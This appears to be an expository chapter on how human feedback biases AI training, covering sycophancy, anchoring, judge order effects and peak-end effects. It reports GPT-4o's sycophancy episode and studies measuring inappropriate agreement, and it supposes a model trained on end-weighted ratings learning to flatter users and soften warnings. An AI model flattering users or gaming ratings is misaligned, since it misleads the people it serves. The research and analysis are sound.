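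OpenAI says that its automated evaluations before the release generally looked good, as did an A/B test, in which different users get different versions. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they had not flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its release checks, although its researchers had discussed the risk for some time. The company had to decide whether to delay the update because of the testers' impressions alone, and it released the model because users had responded well. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

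By Sunday 27 April, something was clearly wrong. That night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In a fuller and more cautious account on 2 May, it blamed a combination of changes. OpenAI said that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. It also said that memory could make sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

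The accounts don't establish how much the thumbs signal contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI could have tested this by training the same model with all the other changes and without that signal, but neither account reports such an experiment. The accounts also don't show why users gave the ratings they did. Users may have liked being flattered, or those who did may have been more likely to leave a rating.

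Acquiescence is an unlikely explanation, because people who click a thumbs button aren't being asked to agree with a statement. Reversing the wording of a question would not have revealed this problem. OpenAI has since said that it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and block a release over behavioural concerns even when A/B results are good.

### What later work has shown

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) made the preference-data explanation more precise by separating warranted from unwarranted agreement. They had a language model grade replies in three public datasets of human choices, including the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues had used. The model rated each reply on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement and judged whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

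| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | More agreeable reply's share of wins, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowd workers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena, open to the public | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment, annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference modest, and much of it appeared where the user was right. Still, at 59%, it is about as strong as the preference for longer replies. They did not train a model on these choices, so nobody knows how much of the preference would carry over to a trained model. They also warn that, when users are right, a model could learn from their choices that agreement is good in general.

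The datasets differed most when agreeing with the user was a mistake. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable reply's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, but in Community Alignment it lost slightly more often than it won. Chatbot Arena's votes come from people using chatbots for their own purposes, while Community Alignment's ratings come from annotators recruited for research on diverse values. The difference could come from the people, the prompts or the instructions, but it suggests that how developers collect feedback affects how much that feedback rewards flattery.

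Sycophancy can also arise without human raters. In a second experiment, a language model graded replies according to written criteria for values such as supportiveness. Some criteria openly rewarded agreement, including one for social harmony that favoured replies avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. After 1,000 training steps, a small model trained to emphasise such values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% for models trained to suppress them. The researchers had chosen 20 values likely to cause trouble, and randomly chosen values had mixed effects.

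The largest effect they measured came after training. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. This somewhat supports OpenAI's suspicion about memory, although the users and profiles were synthetic. Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately between 0.2% and 48% of the time, so a high rate is not inevitable, at least on tests like these.

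Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for replies that endorse a user's false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making such replies more common. If every agreeing reply scores 0.5 higher than every correction, the penalty is 0.5. When scores vary, it also depends on how high the best agreeing replies score, because training favours those most. The penalty leaves the model as sycophantic as it was before this stage of training, and it requires a way to detect both agreement and false beliefs. Without the second, the chatbot would also lose reward for correctly telling users they are right.

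## Anchoring, when an answer is pulled towards a number already shown

Anchoring is the tendency to make judgements too close to a number one has just seen or considered. A film service risks anchoring a viewer when it displays "we think you'd give this 4 stars" above the stars she is asked to fill in, because her rating then partly reflects the service's guess.

### A wheel of fortune and a social security number

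In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched them spin a wheel of fortune. They asked each person whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then what the percentage was. The median guess was 25 among people who saw a 10 and 45 among those who saw a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the number and adjust, but stop too soon.

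Few people know how many African countries belong to the UN, so a stray number might easily sway their answer. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec tested whether a stray number also sways people when they say how much they want something. They showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each one for a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay. A random draw could oblige a student to buy, so the answers had consequences.

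| Product | Average price, lowest fifth of numbers | Average price, highest fifth of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |

Students with high numbers offered about three times as much as those with low numbers, yet more than 95% of students valued the keyboard above the trackball. Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness: the level of the answers is arbitrary, but their order makes sense. In another experiment, people heard an unpleasant noise, then considered whether they would listen again for 10 cents in one group or 50 cents in the other. They then named the payment they would require for repeats of various lengths. The average was 40 cents in the 10-cent group and 60 cents in the 50-cent group, although everyone knew what the noise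 was like. Whether people have a stable value in mind before they are asked is a separate question.

What anchoring does to a system depends on whether every item comes with the same number. Suppose an answer moves a fraction $k$ of the way from the underlying value $u$ to the displayed number $p$:

$$y = u + k(p - u) = (1-k)\,u + k\,p$$

If the number shown, $p$, is the same for every item, the anchor is a respondent-level bias and leaves the order of the items intact, as with the keyboard and the trackball. But a recommender shows a different number for each film. Suppose a viewer values film A at 3.0 and film B at 3.4, the system predicts 4.0 and 2.5, and $k$ is 0.3, so each rating moves 30% of the way towards the prediction. She will rate A at 3.30 and B at 3.13, even though she prefers B.

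### Which anchors survived replication

Later experiments supported the social security result less than the wheel of fortune result. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (2019) notes that anchoring on factual questions replicated across 36 samples, with stronger effects than in the original research. Results for product valuations were inconsistent, and a direct replication of Ariely and colleagues' experiment failed. *Anchoring in Economics*, a meta-analysis by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides of 53 studies of what people would pay or accept, describes the same shift from strong early findings to weaker later ones. Brzozowicz's *The Robustness of the Anchoring Effect in Valuation Tasks* reports four experiments with a cosmetic product. Only the real price of a similar product influenced what people would pay, and the influence was significant only when they didn't have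 to pay.

The largest review, Schley and Weingarten's *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, helps reconcile these findings. Across 2,601 effect sizes, answers given after high and low anchors differed by about 0.8 standard deviations on average. The effect remained large after adjustment for unpublished studies that found no effect. It was smaller or absent when the anchor was random, when it measured something other than what the question asked about, and when people were paid for accurate answers.

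A predicted star rating has none of these three weaknesses. It is about the item itself and usually uses the same scale as the answer, and the viewer loses nothing by answering carelessly. The failed replications used arbitrary numbers, so they give a company that displays predictions little reason to think its ratings are unaffected.

### Rating a sitcom after seeing the system's guess

Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues tested the effect of such predictions in three laboratory experiments, reported in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (2011). In the first, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from 1 to 5 stars, with half stars allowed. Most saw an invented prediction of either 1.5 or 4.5 stars, supposedly from a recommender system, either before the episode or between watching and rating it. Other viewers were told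 that the system was "in its early stages of development" and its prediction tentative. People who saw no prediction gave the episode an average of 3.22 stars.

| Prediction | Shown before the episode | Shown after the episode | Shown before, described as tentative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 stars | 3.48 | 3.43 | 3.08 |
| 1.5 stars | 2.78 | 2.88 | 2.83 |
| Difference | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.25 |

Whether people saw the number before or after watching the show made no significant difference. If the number had changed how people experienced the show, it should have had less effect on those who had already watched it. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that the pull probably occurs while people are working out their answer.

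They also conclude that distrust weakens anchoring, because the difference of 0.25 was not statistically significant. But with about 30 people in each group, the drop from 0.70 to 0.25 has a standard error of about 0.35, so it could easily be chance.

The second experiment used a real recommender system, trained on ratings from the first. Each of 197 people watched a show they had not seen before. The system showed them its actual prediction, a prediction raised or lowered by 1.5 stars, or nothing. On average, viewers who saw the raised number rated their show 0.40 stars above the actual prediction, and those who saw the lowered number rated it 0.12 stars below. Viewers who saw the actual prediction gave the same average rating as those who saw nothing.

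In the third experiment, 61 people first rated 50 jokes so that the system could learn their tastes. They then rated 40 more while seeing the system's predictions, 30 of which the researchers had altered.

| Alteration to the prediction | Average rating minus true prediction |
|---|---|
| −1.5 | −0.53 |
| −1.0 | −0.41 |
| −0.5 | −0.23 |
| None | −0.20 |
| +0.5 | +0.07 |
| +1.0 | +0.28 |
| +1.5 | +0.53 |

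Ratings moved by about 0.35 stars for every star of alteration. The same calculation gives lower figures for the sitcom with a confident prediction (0.23) and for the second experiment (0.17). The correlation between the alteration and a person's ratings averaged 0.37 but varied widely from person to person, from −0.27 to 0.87.

Participants had no stake in these ratings, but a later experiment suggests the lack of a stake does not explain the effect. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (2022), describe sales of digital songs in which buyers named their own price. Raising a song's displayed rating by one star increased what buyers would pay by almost 20%, even when they had to listen to a sample first.

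### Changing the display

Showing a prediction as a picture instead of a number might reduce the pull. In *Reducing Recommender System Biases* (2019), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues compared seven ways of displaying predicted ratings for jokes. They raised some predictions by one star and lowered others by one star, then measured how far apart the resulting ratings were.

| Display | Difference between ratings after raised and lowered predictions |
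|---|---|
| Precise number | 0.80 |
| Vague number | 0.77 |
| Stars only | 0.67 |
| Stars with a number | 0.60 |
| Precise graphic | 0.49 |
| Vague graphic | 0.48 |
| Binary | 0.45 |

Even the best display left more than half of the bias. The bias arises partly because people can copy a number straight into their answer. In a second experiment, the difference averaged 0.75 stars when the prediction and the answer were both numeric or both graphic, and 0.52 when their formats differed.

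Replacing the personal prediction with other users' average rating doesn't help either. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding effects of personalized vs. aggregate ratings on user preferences*, found that the two had similar effects, and that showing both had no more effect than showing one. According to the 2022 review by Adomavicius and colleagues, lists of top recommendations produced no discernible bias when shown without ratings, but the same lists with ratings did.

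### How anchoring makes a wrong prediction look better

Suppose a user values a film at 3 stars, the system displays 4, and her answer moves 30% of the way towards it, to 3.3. The system is wrong by 1.0, but the company compares 4 with 3.3 and measures an error of 0.7. By the equation above, the measured error is always $(1-k)$ times the true error.

This can lead the company to choose the wrong system, because ratings collected while one system's predictions are shown favour that system in any later comparison. A rival system might have predicted 2.5 for the same film. Its true error would be only 0.5, but its error against the recorded 3.3 would be 0.8, so it would appear worse than the system that predicted 4.

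The company then retrains on the 3.3. If the user never rates the film again, the system can fit her rating exactly and will go on predicting 3.3. The measured error is then zero, although the true error is 0.3. If she rates the film again after each retraining, and the system always predicts her latest answer, the true error shrinks quickly.

| Rating | System displays | User answers | Measured error | True error |
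|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.00 | 3.30 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Second | 3.30 | 3.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Third | 3.09 | 3.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

A system that averages all her ratings takes longer to correct the error, and after ten ratings its estimate would still be 0.07 too high. But people seldom rate the same film ten times. If the error is in the estimate of the film's quality, new viewers can correct it, since each new rating pulls the estimate back towards its real value. An error in the estimate of one person's taste lasts longer, because only her own ratings can correct it. That error also affects predictions for similar films.

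Adomavicius and colleagues ask how far a system could pull people's preferences if it kept giving biased recommendations. In this simple model, retraining without deliberate inflation makes the error smaller each time, as long as people move only part of the way to the number they are shown. But if a shop always adds one star to the predictions for a film it wants to sell, the user's ratings settle at 3.43 and the displayed prediction at 4.43. The inflation lasts as long as the shop keeps adding the star, and her ratings appear to confirm that she likes the film more than she does.

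The 30% in the example probably exaggerates the gain in apparent accuracy. If answers moved 30% of the way to any displayed number, showing an unaltered prediction would cut the typical gap between prediction and rating by 30%. Judging from the averages and spreads in the 2011 experiments, the gap fell by less than 8% for jokes and not at all for television shows. This may be because much of the gap comes from random variation in how people answer, which showing a prediction doesn't reduce. The altered predictions show that a wrong number shifts ratings, but not how much a company overestimates its accuracy in practice.

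### When the previous rating is the anchor

A rating may also be drawn towards the one the user gave just before. *Anchoring Bias in Online Voting* (Yang, Zhang and Zhou, 2012) looked for this in a million film ratings from MovieLens and about 27,000 ratings from WikiLens, where people rate many kinds of things. More than 70% of users had a positive correlation between successive ratings, compared with fewer than 50% when the researchers shuffled the order. The correlation was weaker between ratings that were further apart in the sequence.

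Much of this pattern may not be anchoring. After rating a film that most people disliked, MovieLens users gave the next one an average of 2.72 stars, compared with 4.16 after a widely admired film. But people often rate similar films in a row, so the next film was usually of similar quality. Compared with each film's own average, ratings were 0.05 lower after a disliked film and 0.03 higher after an admired one. That leaves only 0.09 of the 1.44-star difference, and some of that could come from a run of films that happen to suit the user's taste. The order of the films wasn't randomized, so we can't tell from these data how much of the remainder is anchoring.

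The annotators described earlier flagged fewer tweets as hateful as the session went on, though the decline was small, according to Beck's (2025) dissertation, *Improving Annotation Quality*. Either fatigue or anchoring could explain it. In both cases, if all annotators see the tweets in the same order, the later tweets will get too few flags, and a model may learn that whatever those tweets have in common is harmless.

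### Which reply comes first

An annotator comparing two replies usually sees no number, but the first reply may set the standard for the second. This is an order effect rather than anchoring in the strict sense. Researchers have recently measured it mostly in language models used in place of human annotators, because they can easily show a model the same pair in both orders.

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four models on 1,200 pairs of summaries, showing each pair in both orders. When the models had to pick a winner, GPT-OSS-120b contradicted itself by choosing the same position both times in 24% of pairs. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 53%, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

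Other judges differ just as much. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the first reply won on 21 of 29 questions with GPT-4o-mini. With GPT-4.1-mini it won on 17, which is within the range of chance. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined 27 runs in which models chose between texts. Position decided between 8% and 84% of the choices in each run, with a median of 40%, and in one run GPT-3.5 chose the second text nine times out of ten. The effect was much smaller in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), where judges ranked five replies. Without a position effect, each position would have come first 20% of the time, and the actual shares ranged from 17.9% to 22.4%. Because models vary this much, none of these figures can replace a measurement on human annotators.

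The harm depends on whether a reply's position is linked to which model wrote it. Suppose being first adds 1.0 to a reply's advantage on the Bradley-Terry scale, and a new model's replies are 0.5 worse than the old model's. If the new model's reply always comes first, it will win 62% of comparisons. If the order is random, it will win 62% when it comes first and 18% when it comes second, or 40% overall. The old model then correctly comes out ahead, although its measured lead is 0.4 instead of 0.5.

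### Labels that an AI suggests

To save work, many developers have a language model propose a label and ask a person to confirm or correct it. Like a predicted rating, the proposed label is an anchor that varies by item, and it comes from a system whose output the person is supposed to check.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested this in a preregistered experiment (one planned in advance) with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations across two subjective tasks. Annotators who saw the model's suggestions often adopted them, and the overall distribution of labels moved closer to the model's. These annotators felt more confident but worked no faster.

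The researchers then graded the model against the assisted labels. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms, was much higher than against labels from people who had worked alone, by as much as 0.56 for some labels. The film example showed the same kind of distortion, but the effect here is far larger. For example, suppose a model mislabels 20 of 100 posts and the reviewers catch half of those mistakes. The model is right 80% of the time but appears to be right 90% of the time. Training on the reviewed labels also teaches the model to repeat the ten mistakes the reviewers missed.

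Reviewers correct less when correcting takes more effort. Beck showed people labels that supposedly came from an AI and found that they corrected fewer of them if marking an error also meant supplying the right value. That fits satisficing, since accepting the label was the quickest way to finish. People who were more sceptical of AI judged the labels more accurately. But sceptics may just be more careful people, so this does not show that warning others about the AI would improve their work.

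### Hiding, randomising and correcting

The surest way to prevent anchoring on a predicted rating is to hide the prediction until the user has submitted her own rating. Hiding it only on the rating screen may not be enough, because in the sitcom experiment a number shown before the episode still influenced ratings given after it. Little is known about how long the influence lasts, and a viewer who rates a film a week later may have forgotten the prediction. A ranked list without numbers would still help her choose. A company that displays predictions could hide them from a random 5% of users and measure the predictions' accuracy using only those users' ratings.

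For AI-suggested labels, the equivalent is to collect the annotator's own label before showing the suggestion. The suggestions in the 2025 experiment saved no time, so hiding them there would have added little expense. To test the model fairly, a developer needs at least a sample of labels from people who never saw a suggestion.

A developer can't hide the order of two replies, because one has to come first. Randomising the order costs nothing, but each comparison still contains the error. With an AI judge, the developer can run both orders and keep only the consistent verdicts. At the median position effect of 40%, the developer would pay to judge every pair twice and then discard two fifths of the pairs. Human annotators shown both orders might also remember the pair and repeat their first choice.

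Correcting ratings afterwards is the only option for data that already exist. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, in *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems completed research paper*, explore an algorithm that adjusts the ratings users have submitted. In the simple model, the correction reverses the pull:

$$u = \frac{y - k\,p}{1-k}$$

With a rating of 3.3, a prediction of 4 and $k = 0.3$, the correction gives (3.3 − 1.2)/0.7, or 3.0. But if the user ignored the prediction and meant 3.3, the correction introduces an error of 0.3. Dividing by 0.7 also makes any random error in her rating 43% larger.

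In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues analysed more than 50,000 estimates and concluded that the available measures of how easily someone is anchored are unreliable. A separate $k$ for each person may therefore not solve the first problem. A company can more safely correct averages over many users, but it still needs a record of the prediction each user saw. Without that record, it can't work out how much to subtract from each rating.

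## Peak-end effects, when a whole experience is rated afterwards

Suppose a user spends an hour planning a holiday with a chatbot, then gets a pop-up survey on how satisfied she was with the conversation. She will probably answer from memory rather than reread the whole conversation, and she will remember some moments better than others.

According to the peak-end rule, people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment, good or bad, and by how it ended. The length of the experience hardly affects their judgement, a finding called duration neglect. Remembered satisfaction (how satisfied someone later reports having been) can therefore differ from experienced satisfaction (how satisfied they were at each moment). A survey after the event measures only remembered satisfaction.

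*From Experience to Memory* describes the first explicit test of the rule, from 1993. People moved a slider to show how they felt during short, plotless film clips, then rated each clip as a whole. The most extreme slider position and the final one together predicted the overall rating best. Some clips came in a version three times as long, but the extra length had no separate effect on the ratings.

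### Ninety seconds in cold water

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues asked 32 male students to hold one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In another trial, the students held the other hand in the water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the researchers warmed the water by about one degree without telling them. The extra 30 seconds were still unpleasant, but average discomfort fell from 8.3 to 5.7 on a scale from 0 to 14. The students then chose which trial to repeat.

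Of the 32 students, 22 chose the long trial, although the short one would have caused less pain. Among the 21 whose discomfort had dropped by at least two points, 17 chose the long trial, while the remaining 11 students split almost evenly. On average, the students correctly judged which trial had lasted longer, but these judgments had little relation to their choices. In a replication without moment-by-moment ratings, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial, so the original result probably didn't occur because the ratings drew attention to the ending.

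The experiment is better evidence for duration neglect than for the peak-end rule. The long trial's milder ending also lowered its average discomfort, so a student who averaged over the whole trial would have made the same choice as one who remembered only the worst and last moments. Mason, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs between remembering and online evaluation in retrospective evaluation*, describe duration neglect as averaging the parts of an experience when adding them up would usually represent it better.

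Kahneman and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that better distinguishes the peak-end rule from averaging. People saw discomfort ratings that someone had supposedly given every five minutes, and they judged the series 2, 5, 8 to be much worse than 2, 5, 8, 4. The longer series has more total discomfort (19 against 15) and only a slightly lower average (4.75 against 5). The average of its worst and last ratings is 6, compared with 8 for the shorter series, so the peak-end rule fits the large difference in judgement better.

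### A milder ending for 682 patients

In *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman tested the same idea in a hospital. For a random half of 682 patients, the doctor let the tip of the instrument rest in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This made the procedure slightly longer and its last minutes less painful. Patients reported their pain every minute and rated the whole procedure afterwards. The researchers used billing records to see who came back for another colonoscopy over about the next five years.

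| | Usual procedure | Milder ending |
|---|---|---|
| Worst pain, 0 to 10 | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Pain in the last three minutes, 0 to 10 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Remembered discomfort, 0 to 10 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The milder ending improved patients' memories a little, but its effect on whether they returned is less certain, because a difference of five percentage points could be chance in a trial of this size. After adjustment for earlier colonoscopies, the reason for the procedure and abnormal findings, the odds of returning were 41% higher with the milder ending (confidence interval 2% to 96%). The adjustment is reasonable, since fewer patients in that group had a previous colonoscopy or an abnormal result, and both make a return more likely. However, the researchers chose these three factors because they predicted returns in the same data, so the adjusted figure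 is less reliable than if they had planned the adjustment in advance.

The trial also counts against a strict reading of the peak-end rule. Remembered discomfort correlated at 0.56 with average pain, 0.44 with the worst pain, 0.33 with pain in the last three minutes and only 0.10 with duration.

### What a correlation of 0.58 does and doesn't show

Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 effect sizes and found that peaks and ends had a correlation of 0.581 with the later judgement of the whole experience. Duration had essentially no effect. The average of all moments predicted the judgement about as well as peaks and ends did.

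Peaks and endings would predict people's judgements of an experience even if they relied only on the average, because someone who enjoys most of an experience will usually also have a high peak and a good ending. Such predictions therefore don't show that people ignore the average. *Retrospective Evaluation of Sequential Events and the Influence of Preference-Dependent Working Memory* cites a theoretical result that the peak-end rule and the averaging rule can coincide when feelings persist from one moment to the next and people differ from each other.

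A large study of everyday happiness can be used to estimate how much of the correlation arises in this way. In *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025) analysed 131,575 reports from 1,889 people, who recorded how happy they felt several times a day for four weeks and afterwards rated the statement "In general, I feel happy". Their average happiness over the four weeks correlated with this later rating (0.68), with their happiness at their happiest moment (0.57) and with their happiness at the last moment they reported (0.63).

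If people had based the later answer on their average alone, with some random error, the happiest moment would still correlate with the answer at 0.68 × 0.57, or 0.39, and the last moment at 0.68 × 0.63, or 0.43. An equal mix of the two would correlate at about 0.49. The actual correlation for this mix is about 0.60, close to the figure in the meta-analysis, so most of that correlation could arise without any peak-end effect.

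A fairer test is whether peaks and ends still predict the later answer among people with the same average. The table shows how many standard deviations the later answer changes when one predictor rises by one standard deviation and the other two stay constant.

| What people rated afterwards | Average | Happiest moment | Last moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In general, I feel happy" | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
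| "Over the past 4 weeks, I felt happy" | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Their average response during the four weeks | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The peak and the ending both mattered for the general statement, though much less than the average did. Only the ending mattered for the statement about the past four weeks, and neither had a significant effect when people estimated their average response. But only about 400 people answered each of the more specific questions, and the confidence interval for the last 0.04 extends to 0.13, so the ending may have mattered nearly as much there as it did for the general statement. When Scharbert and colleagues used the happiest week instead of the happiest moment as the peak, it influenced even the estimates of the average response.

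The peak and end of an experience don't fully explain the gap between how people felt and how they remember feeling. People who reported their feelings over four weeks later remembered being both happier and more anxious than they had reported at the time.

The peak-end rule seems to work best for short, intense episodes. Mah and Bernstein (2019), in *No peak-end rule for simple positive experiences observed in children and adults*, found little sign of it in three experiments with small pleasures. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites research in three national samples where people's judgement of a whole day followed the average of its moments, weighted by how long each lasted, and depended little on the ending. Scharbert and colleagues point to a holiday study that found peak and end effects but had not controlled for the average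 of the moments. An ordinary conversation with a chatbot is short but rarely intense, so the psychological research gives no clear prediction for it.

### Do later replies count for more?

Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, looked for such an effect in conversations with four chatbots. Crowd workers exchanged six messages with a chatbot, judged each reply as it arrived and gave an overall rating from 1 to 5 at the end. Ratings of later replies generally had more influence on the overall rating, which Smith and colleagues describe as a possible recency bias, where people give too much weight to what happened last. But every conversation opened with "Hi!", and the first replies were mostly pleasantries. Workers may have given these replies little weight because they contained little to judge.

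In Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022), *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, outside annotators rated 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. A successful suggestion in the final turn influenced the overall rating more than earlier turns did. Annotators also gave satisfactory ratings to 64% of the conversations they had marked as inefficient, meaning that the recommender had not found a suitable film within the first three exchanges.

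Satisfaction ratings of search sessions show a similar pattern. *Investigating Cognitive Effects in Session-level Search User Satisfaction* (2019), a laboratory study of complex search tasks, reports that users' satisfaction with a whole session was most closely related to their satisfaction with the last query. *Session-level Normalization and Click-through Data Enhancement for Session-based Evaluation* (2024) reports that quality measures that account for this recency effect match users' satisfaction better than older measures do.

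None of this establishes an error of memory, because the last turn is often where users get what they came for. Someone who wants a film to watch tonight has good reason to care most about the suggestion she accepts. Chu and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their conversational search study, where giving the early turns more weight improved predictions of which conversation a user had preferred. Perhaps users of that service asked their main question first.

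Newer work suggests that the course of the whole conversation matters. In *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (2025), satisfaction was lowest when a strong first reply gave way to erratic ones, and highest when a poor start led into a very stable conversation. It also fell sharply when the user stayed consistent while the model's replies became less relevant. These results fit a preference for good endings and a preference for improvement equally well. The researchers chose these patterns because they were the strongest among many pairs of signals, so some may not hold up in new data.

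A randomised experiment could separate the effect of memory on ratings from the value of the answers. Researchers could give every participant the same answers to a set of independent questions, such as six facts about a city, with one poor answer placed first for half the participants and last for the rest. If conversations that ended with the poor answer got lower ratings, the difference would have to come from the order.

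### What a model learns from one score per conversation

Suppose users rate every reply in three conversations from 1 to 5 and then rate each conversation as a whole. Under a strict peak-end rule, the overall rating is the midpoint between the ratings of the best reply (the peak) and the last reply. The final column gives the peak and end together a third of the weight and the average rating two thirds, roughly the split that Scharbert and colleagues' results imply for the general question about happiness.

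| Ratings of the four replies | Average | Strict peak-end rule | One third peak-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 2, 2, 3, 5 | 3.00 | 5.00 | 3.67 |
| 3, 3, 4, 5 | 3.75 | 5.00 | 4.17 |

Under the strict rule, the conversation with two poor replies scores one point higher than the consistently good one. Under the milder weighting it scores lower, but by 0.33 instead of 1.00. The third conversation still scores higher than the consistently good one, despite a lower average.

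If a developer has only the overall rating, the simplest way to assign credit to individual replies is to give each one the rating of its conversation. Under the strict rule, the two replies that users rated 2 would then count as 5s in training, while the four replies they rated 4 would count as 4s. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* that a rating of a whole conversation can't identify which reply satisfied or disappointed the user.

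Some of these mistakes average out with more data, because poor openings also occur in conversations that end badly, but the extra weight on endings remains. With the one-third weighting and $n$ replies, improving an ordinary reply by one point raises the overall rating by $\frac{2}{3n}$, while improving the last reply raises it by $\frac{2}{3n} + \frac{1}{6}$. If the last reply is also the best, the rating rises by another $\frac{1}{6}$.

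| | Ordinary reply | Last reply | Last reply, if it is also the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation of 4 replies | +0.17 | +0.33 | +0.50 |
| Conversation of 20 replies | +0.03 | +0.20 | +0.37 |

In the short conversation, improving the ending raises the rating two or three times as much as the same improvement elsewhere, and in the long one, six to eleven times as much. Training a model on such ratings would create an incentive to focus on endings, and that incentive would grow with conversation length.

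The model can learn to recognize signs that a conversation is probably ending, such as the user saying thanks. It might then add a cheerful summary or praise the user's choices, neither of which improves the holiday plan. It might also learn to avoid bad news near the end. Peaks can be negative too, so a blunt warning that a flight connection is impossible could dominate the user's memory of an otherwise pleasant hour. A softer warning would get a higher rating, even if the user then missed her flight.

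If people hardly take an experience's length into account when rating it (duration neglect), a chatbot that needs an hour for a ten-minute task may get nearly the same rating as a quick one. *How Does Conversation Length Impact User's Satisfaction?* (2024) found no simple trend in either direction when researchers controlled the length of conversations. That is compatible with duration neglect, but longer conversations may also have been more useful. A developer who wants to save users time should measure the time directly.

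Pairwise comparisons of single replies largely avoid these problems, but they miss faults that only appear over a whole conversation, such as repetition.

### Asking at every reply, asking later or asking more precisely

Rating each reply as it arrives removes most of the need to rely on memory, and it shows the developer where a conversation went wrong. But it doesn't always reveal more than an overall judgement. Smith and colleagues compared a chatbot trained on dialogue with a version without that training. When workers chose between their replies at every turn, the trained chatbot won more turns in 93% of conversations. When other workers compared whole conversations, they preferred it only 70% of the time. When a large chatbot was compared with a small one, however, the large one won more turns in 49% of conversations and was preferred in 56% of the whole-conversation comparisons. Smith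 and colleagues suggest that small differences may become visible only over a whole conversation.

Few users will rate every reply to a long series of questions. An AI judge could fill in the missing ratings, but so far such judges are far too inaccurate to rely on for a single reply. Wang and colleagues built one that used each user's past ratings and tested it on 6,474 replies that 90 users had rated. Its scores had a correlation of 0.36 with the users' own, compared with at most 0.21 for AI judges without a user history.

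A less demanding option is to copy the happiness study and ask about one randomly chosen reply, right after it appears. Over many conversations, these answers would estimate average experienced satisfaction without giving endings extra weight. The company, rather than the user, has to choose when to ask, because some users react mainly when saying goodbye, and their timing would overrepresent endings even if their memory were accurate. Users who ignore the request would still be missing from the data.

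The evidence on waiting before asking is mixed. Smith and colleagues cite research in which recency effects are stronger when people judge immediately, which is a reason not to show a survey straight after the last reply. But the delay made no difference in the film-clip experiment, according to *How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences*. The study of outpatient care mentioned above cites work in which peaks and ends predicted people's judgements less well the longer they waited. After somewhere between three and seven weeks, people relied more on general knowledge about such events and less on the details of the event itself. A user surveyed after two months might therefore report her general opinion of the chatbot instead of rating the conversation.

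The better reason to wait is that after the holiday the user knows whether the plan worked, which is also the reason for the hindsight ratings described earlier. Waiting helps even if her memory of the conversation is no more balanced by then.

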